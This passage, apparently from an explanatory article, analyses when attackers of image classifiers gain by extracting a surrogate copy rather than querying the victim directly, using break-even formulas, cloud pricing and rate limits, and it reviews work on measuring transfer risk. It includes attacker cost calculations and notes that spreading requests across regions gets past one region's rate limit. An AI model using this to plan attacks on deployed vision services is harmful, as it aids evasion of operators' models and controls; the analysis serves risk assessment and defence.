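The number of queries the direct attack needs matters much more. The next table applies the formula to three of the models that Suya and colleagues attacked with NES in 2019.

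| Victim and goal | $p$ | $q$ | $E$ = 10,000 | $E$ = 200,000 | $E$ = 4,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 63.6% | 1,091 | 10 | 184 | 3,672 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, any wrong label | 10.1% | 7,371 | 2 | 28 | 544 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 3.4% | 18,797 | 1 | 11 | 214 |

A copy makes up for the queries spent on it soonest where transfer works worst, because direct search needs even more queries there. The bottom row's extraction figure is optimistic, since nobody has shown that 10,000 queries are enough to make a useful copy of an ImageNet model with a thousand labels.

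Better direct attacks, by contrast, raise the number of successes a copy must produce to save queries. NES is an old method. If a newer one needed only 200 queries per success on CIFAR-10, the 10,000-query copy would have to produce 51 successes and the 4-million-query copy more than 20,000.

### When the attacker can't choose

The offline formula assumes that the attacker will accept success on any picture. An attacker who wants to alter one particular picture must still make all the queries needed to build the copy, and then has a 63.6% chance of success. NES succeeded on 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and used 1,078 queries per picture, including failures. For a single picture, even the copy in the table that needs the fewest queries takes about nine times as many as NES.

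The hybrid column is the better guide for an attacker who has a fixed set of pictures to alter. The hybrid attack succeeded on 99.8% of pictures, so this attacker rarely has to give one up. But the copy must be used for about 45% more successes before it saves as many queries as were spent on it than it would for an attacker who can discard the failures.

Updates to the victim can also shorten the time a copy is useful. At five successes a day, a copy built with 200,000 queries takes 37 days to save that many, and the operator may replace the model before then. But the replacement will usually do the same task, so some examples made on the old copy should still transfer. If the attacker has plenty of pictures, even a much lower transfer rate may be good enough.

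A ready-made surrogate makes $E$ zero. The offline attack then beats direct search from the first success if $p$ is above $1/q$, which is less than 0.1% for CIFAR-10. The attacker's real choice is between the public model and the copy. If they transfer at rates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the copy pays once

$$N > \frac{E}{1/p_0 - 1/p_1}$$

Suppose attacks made on a public model transfer 3.4% of the time, and a copy built with 10,000 queries would raise that to 63.6%. The copy saves the attacker about 28 queries per success, so it takes 360 successes to save as many queries as were spent building it. Extraction therefore makes sense mainly for attackers who have no suitable public model, or who have too few pictures to waste most of them on failed attacks.

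Penalties for flagged queries can favour the copy, as an example with guessed flagging rates shows. Suppose one flagged query counts as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, and the victim flags nearly all of the 1,091 queries in a direct search because the search starts from a forbidden picture. If the victim flags a tenth of the 10,000 extraction queries, the copy has a lower weighted query total than direct search from the first success. If it flags half of them, the copy's total is lower from the fifth success.

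### Prices and rate limits

Most of these query budgets cost little at the prices of commercial vision services. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, labelling is free for the first 1,000 images a month and then costs $1.50 per 1,000, up to 5 million. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million in a month and $0.80 per 1,000 for the next four million.

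Both companies limit how fast a customer can send images. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label detections a minute per project. Google counts each image, so putting 16 in one request doesn't get round the limit. AWS's default limits for most image operations range from 5 to 100 a second per account, depending on the region and operation (*Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas*). The table uses the lowest of these, 5 a second, and leaves out AWS's free allowance.

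| Queries | Google, price | Google, shortest time | AWS, price | AWS, time at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | free | 3 seconds | $0.10 | 20 seconds |
| 2,000 | $1.50 | 67 seconds | $2.00 | 7 minutes |
| 200,000 | $298.50 | 1 hour 51 minutes | $200 | 11 hours |
| 4,000,000 | $5,998.50 | 37 hours | $3,400 | 9 days |

These limits would not seriously hinder any of the first three attacks. An attacker could run ten 100-query attacks a month on Google's free allowance. Since July 2025, AWS has offered new customers up to $200 in credits, enough at list price to pay for the 200,000-query extraction. Only the 4-million-query extraction costs enough to deter a casual attacker.

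The companies set these limits to manage capacity. Google says its quotas help ensure fairness and reduce spikes in use. A customer's use in one Google project doesn't count against the limit in another. Customers of either company can request higher limits. In a post on its machine-learning blog, AWS proposes spreading requests over several regions to get past the limit in one.

Lower limits would hurt ordinary customers. To keep an account from sending 2,000 queries in a month, an operator would have to allow fewer than 67 a day. The basic example on AWS's price page is a customer who labels 2.5 million images a month. A 200,000-query extraction is 8% of that, so its volume wouldn't look unusual.

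Limits designed for individual users are tighter. X allowed 2,400 posts a day, so one account would need 83 days to make 200,000 queries, though it could make 2,000 in a day. An operator can also disable a sensitive feature by default, as Google does by setting its standard quota for recognising celebrities to zero requests a minute.

Rate limits also affect the two routes differently. Extraction queries from a prepared set of pictures don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them as fast as the service allows. In a random search such as Square Attack, each query depends on the previous answer. If an answer takes half a second, a search of 2,000 queries takes about 17 minutes, however high the limit is.

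### The attacker's own computing time

Counting only queries leaves out the computation on the attacker's own machine. Suya and colleagues criticise this omission in their survey. They also criticise comparing offline attacks after the same number of steps, since a step can take much longer in one method than in another.

Researchers reran a selection of offline attacks on an older graphics card, giving each one 30 minutes for every five pictures. MIDI-FGSM had done slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for 100 steps, but its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both had equal time. More time doesn't always help. Against a victim model trained to resist attacks, one method's success rate peaked after about ten steps, although its loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end.

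The ranking of direct attacks can also change depending on whether they are compared by queries or by computing time. BayesOpt is a decision-based attack that chooses each new query using a statistical model of the victim's answers. Its calculations become slow and need more memory as queries accumulate. With few queries, it fooled Inception v3 more often than RayS did, but RayS had a much higher success rate for the same computing time. When the victim returned every score, Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both measures.

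Local costs can be added to the break-even formula by converting them into queries. If making the copy costs $C$ dollars in computing and one query costs $c$ dollars, then the copy pays once

$$N > \frac{E + C/c}{q - 1/p}$$

Shi and colleagues' method begins with 200,000 generated pictures. Suppose a rented graphics processor makes one picture a second and costs $1 an hour. The pictures then cost about $56, as much as 37,000 queries at Google's price. Including this cost raises the number of successes needed to break even from 10 to 44 for the 10,000-query copy, but only from 184 to 218 for the 200,000-query copy. Even without the cost of training the surrogate, which this calculation leaves out, an attacker with a small query budget may spend more on computing than on queries.

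### Would an attacker go to this trouble?

In the survey, Suya and colleagues cite Apruzzese and others, who analyzed real incidents and found that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate. These attackers care about the total effort, including the hours spent finding a method and making it work.

In the survey's own results, Square Attack's first query alone fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of photographs when any wrong label would do. That query only adds random noise to the picture, before the attack has learned anything from the victim. An attacker who tried noise on one photograph after another would need about three queries per success. A copy that took 10,000 queries to build would have to produce thousands of successes before it saved any queries, so extraction is worth considering only for harder goals, such as a chosen label or a smaller change.

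In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that published attacks usually assume unrestricted access to the model and skip reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes the system to learn how it behaves. Researchers also tend to study the model in isolation, although a real system has passwords, logs and staff who watch for unusual activity.

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 attack on a hospital's system for spotting improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model in full. The paper that proposed the attack justified this assumption partly by noting that people can reconstruct a model from its answers. But Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get access to a security tool run by the IT department, and how the nurse would hide so many queries to it. An attacker with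 help from the IT staff could bypass the model.

The attacker also needs to know what other staff have looked up. The weaker version of the attack assumes the attacker knows 30% of a week's records, or nearly 25,000 accesses. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140.

This objection is strong for internal models like the hospital's, where $E$ hardly matters because an outsider can't send even one query. It is much weaker for Cloud Vision or Rekognition, which sell answers to anyone with an account. Researchers have good reason to assume unlimited access when they test a defence, since a defence that fails only after 100,000 queries has still failed, but that assumption is a poor basis for predicting how often such attacks will happen.

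### Measuring the risk of transfer

An operator measuring a model's exposure to offline attacks can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, consider full coverage infeasible because it would require finding every region of possible images where the victim and some surrogate both make mistakes. They propose testing a few surrogates chosen for how much they resemble the victim.

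They measure resemblance by centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The operator runs the same pictures through both networks and makes a table for each, showing how similarly the network responds to every pair of pictures. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far the entries of two tables rise and fall together. The result lies between 0 and 1, much like a correlation. If both networks respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a lorry, the score is high, even if the networks have different designs.

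The procedure has three steps:

1. The operator picks at least one surrogate with a CKA of about 0.55 or more to the victim, and at least one with a CKA of about 0.35 or less. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds select surrogates from near the two ends of the range.
2. The operator makes adversarial examples on each surrogate and records how many fool the victim.
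3. The operator uses regression to estimate the overall risk from these results.

Surrogates similar to the target should produce the most successful attacks, but two that resemble each other may reveal the same weakness. Cox and Bunzel also include dissimilar surrogates to cover more kinds of attack. They recommend more than two surrogates in total, preferably five or more.

They report no experiments with the procedure, so its accuracy is unknown. Earlier work they cite found CKA useful for estimating how often black-box attacks succeed. But CKA compares the models' responses to pictures the operator supplies, and if these are ordinary photographs, it may miss the differences that determine whether an adversarial example transfers. The regression would also rest on very little data, since three surrogates provide only one point more than the two needed to define a straight line.

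Averaging over surrogates can also make a model look safer than it is. If examples from three surrogates fool the victim 5%, 20% and 70% of the time, the average is about 32%, but an attacker who can test a few pictures from each will soon settle on the third. The highest rate is therefore a more useful measure of the risk from surrogates, though it doesn't measure how well the model resists direct queries.
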